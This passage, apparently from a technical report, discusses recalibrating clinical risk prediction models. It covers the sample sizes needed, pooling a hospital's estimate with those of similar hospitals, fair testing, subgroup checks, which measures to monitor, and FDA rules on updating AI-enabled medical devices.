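Estimating the slope requires more events when patients have similar prognostic indices, because there is less variation to estimate it from. These numbers are guides to precision, not minimum requirements. As the example with 300 patients showed, a correction based on very few events can still help if the original error is large.

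Small hospitals may never collect enough events. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. They also ask what "local" should mean, since patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

As a compromise, a hospital can combine its own estimate of the correction factor with the average from similar hospitals. Suppose the average factor is 1 and the log factor has a standard deviation of 0.3 between hospitals. A hospital with 25 events and an estimated factor of 0.60 would then give its own log estimate a weight of 0.09 / (0.09 + 1/25) = 0.69, resulting in a combined factor of 0.70. With more events, the hospital would give its own estimate more weight.

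*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares no recalibration, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and isotonic regression, using simulated local samples of 100 and 500 patients. In one setting the event rate is 3%, so a sample of 100 patients contains three events on average. About one in 20 of these samples contains no events and so gives no usable estimate of the local risk. Even a sample of 500 patients contains only about 15 events.

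The same simulation includes a rule that updates the intercept and slope if a statistical test detects miscalibration. Whether the test detects it depends heavily on sample size. With 50 events, an event rate 20% above the prediction would usually not be statistically significant, whereas with 1,000 events a difference of 7% would be. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how large an error would matter for treatment and check whether the confidence interval includes errors of that size.

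### Testing an update and checking subgroups

A recalibration can seem better than it is even if researchers fit it and test it on different patients. *ARMD-Predict* fitted two kinds of recalibration on one set of data, chose whichever of these or the uncorrected predictions had the lowest calibration error in the test set, and reported that same error. The paper acknowledges that the results are optimistic. A fair test needs patients whose data were used neither to fit the correction nor to choose it, ideally patients treated later.

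Chance also makes a well-calibrated model look somewhat miscalibrated, because an average absolute gap can never be negative. If a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients, the observed frequency will still differ from 10% by 2.4 percentage points on average. Chance gaps are larger with fewer patients, so a small hospital that uses the same alarm level as a large one would get many more false alarms. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) addresses this bias.

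A model can also be well calibrated on average while overestimating risk in some groups and underestimating it in others, so hospitals should check calibration within groups, such as those defined by sex, age or diagnosis. If the model overestimates risk only among patients from one laboratory, a plausible cause is the way that laboratory measures a covariate. If it overestimates risk by a similar factor in every group, better treatment or a change in how doctors record events is more likely.

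*Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a separate intercept and slope for each diagnosis group. This can correct errors that differ between diagnoses, but it can also change how patients with different diagnoses rank by predicted risk, and it leaves fewer events for each estimate. If a hospital tests 20 well-calibrated groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect one false alarm on average. Confirming an error in later patients before correcting it reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm.

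Accurate outcome data matter as much for recalibration as the number of patients. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* gives the example of a dementia model trained on diagnoses backed by specialists and then used in a rural health system, where doctors assign diagnosis codes under time pressure without specialist help. If those doctors miss many cases, recalibrating to their records would make the predicted risks too low.

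### Which measures to monitor

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) shows how the choice of measure can make a useful update look harmful. The paper applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX, a model for diagnosing ovarian tumours. This could not change discrimination, but it moved the calibration curve closer to the diagonal and improved every strictly proper measure. However, most of the improper measures that summarise classification in one number became much worse.

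Sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as high-risk) rose, and specificity (the share without it whom the model classifies as low-risk) fell. This happens when recalibration moves more people above a fixed threshold. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss a case compared with treating someone unnecessarily, and net benefit takes that comparison into account.

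The ratio of observed to expected events is the simplest measure to follow, since it needs the fewest events. The calibration slope and curve can show whether a constant correction is enough. The Brier score is useful for comparing the old and new predictions in the same patients, but a change in the score from one year to the next may only reflect a different event rate.

A fall in the C-index may mean that the model's weights no longer suit the patients. It may also occur because patients have become more alike or because treatment has reduced the differences between them, so researchers should check for these causes before refitting the weights. To do this, they need to monitor covariates and treatments as well as predictions. They should also monitor the outcomes of treated and untreated patients, because a model can keep its calibration or discrimination while patients do worse.

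### US rules on updating AI-enabled devices

In the United States, a company that sells a risk model as a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

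The FDA's separate guidance on changes planned in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. A maker can include planned changes in its application for a device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, carry them out without a new submission for each one. The guidance consists of recommendations, but US law has allowed such plans since December 2022.

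A maker can recalibrate a model without a new submission if an authorised plan covers the recalibration and the maker follows it. The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance lists retraining on new data to improve performance as a suitable type of change, and recalibration appears to fit that description. The plan must describe the change, how it will be made and tested, and its benefits and risks. It can also cover automatic updates and different versions for different hospitals.

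Without such a plan, the makers of many devices need a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A recalibration that moves many patients across a treatment threshold could well do so. Smaller changes may require only internal records, although the rules are stricter for devices that need full premarket approval. The final guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

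The FDA partly addresses Swaminathan and colleagues' concern about causes by recommending that a plan for local versions describe the local conditions that justify them. The agency also expects test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from several other sites. This is hard to apply to a correction meant for one hospital, where later patients from the same hospital would be a more relevant test.

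A plan must also set the results an update has to achieve before release. An unchanged C-index is a useless criterion for recalibration, because even a harmful correction could meet it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's earlier principles for focusing mostly on predictive performance after release, a measure that would not detect a harmful self-fulfilling model.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.
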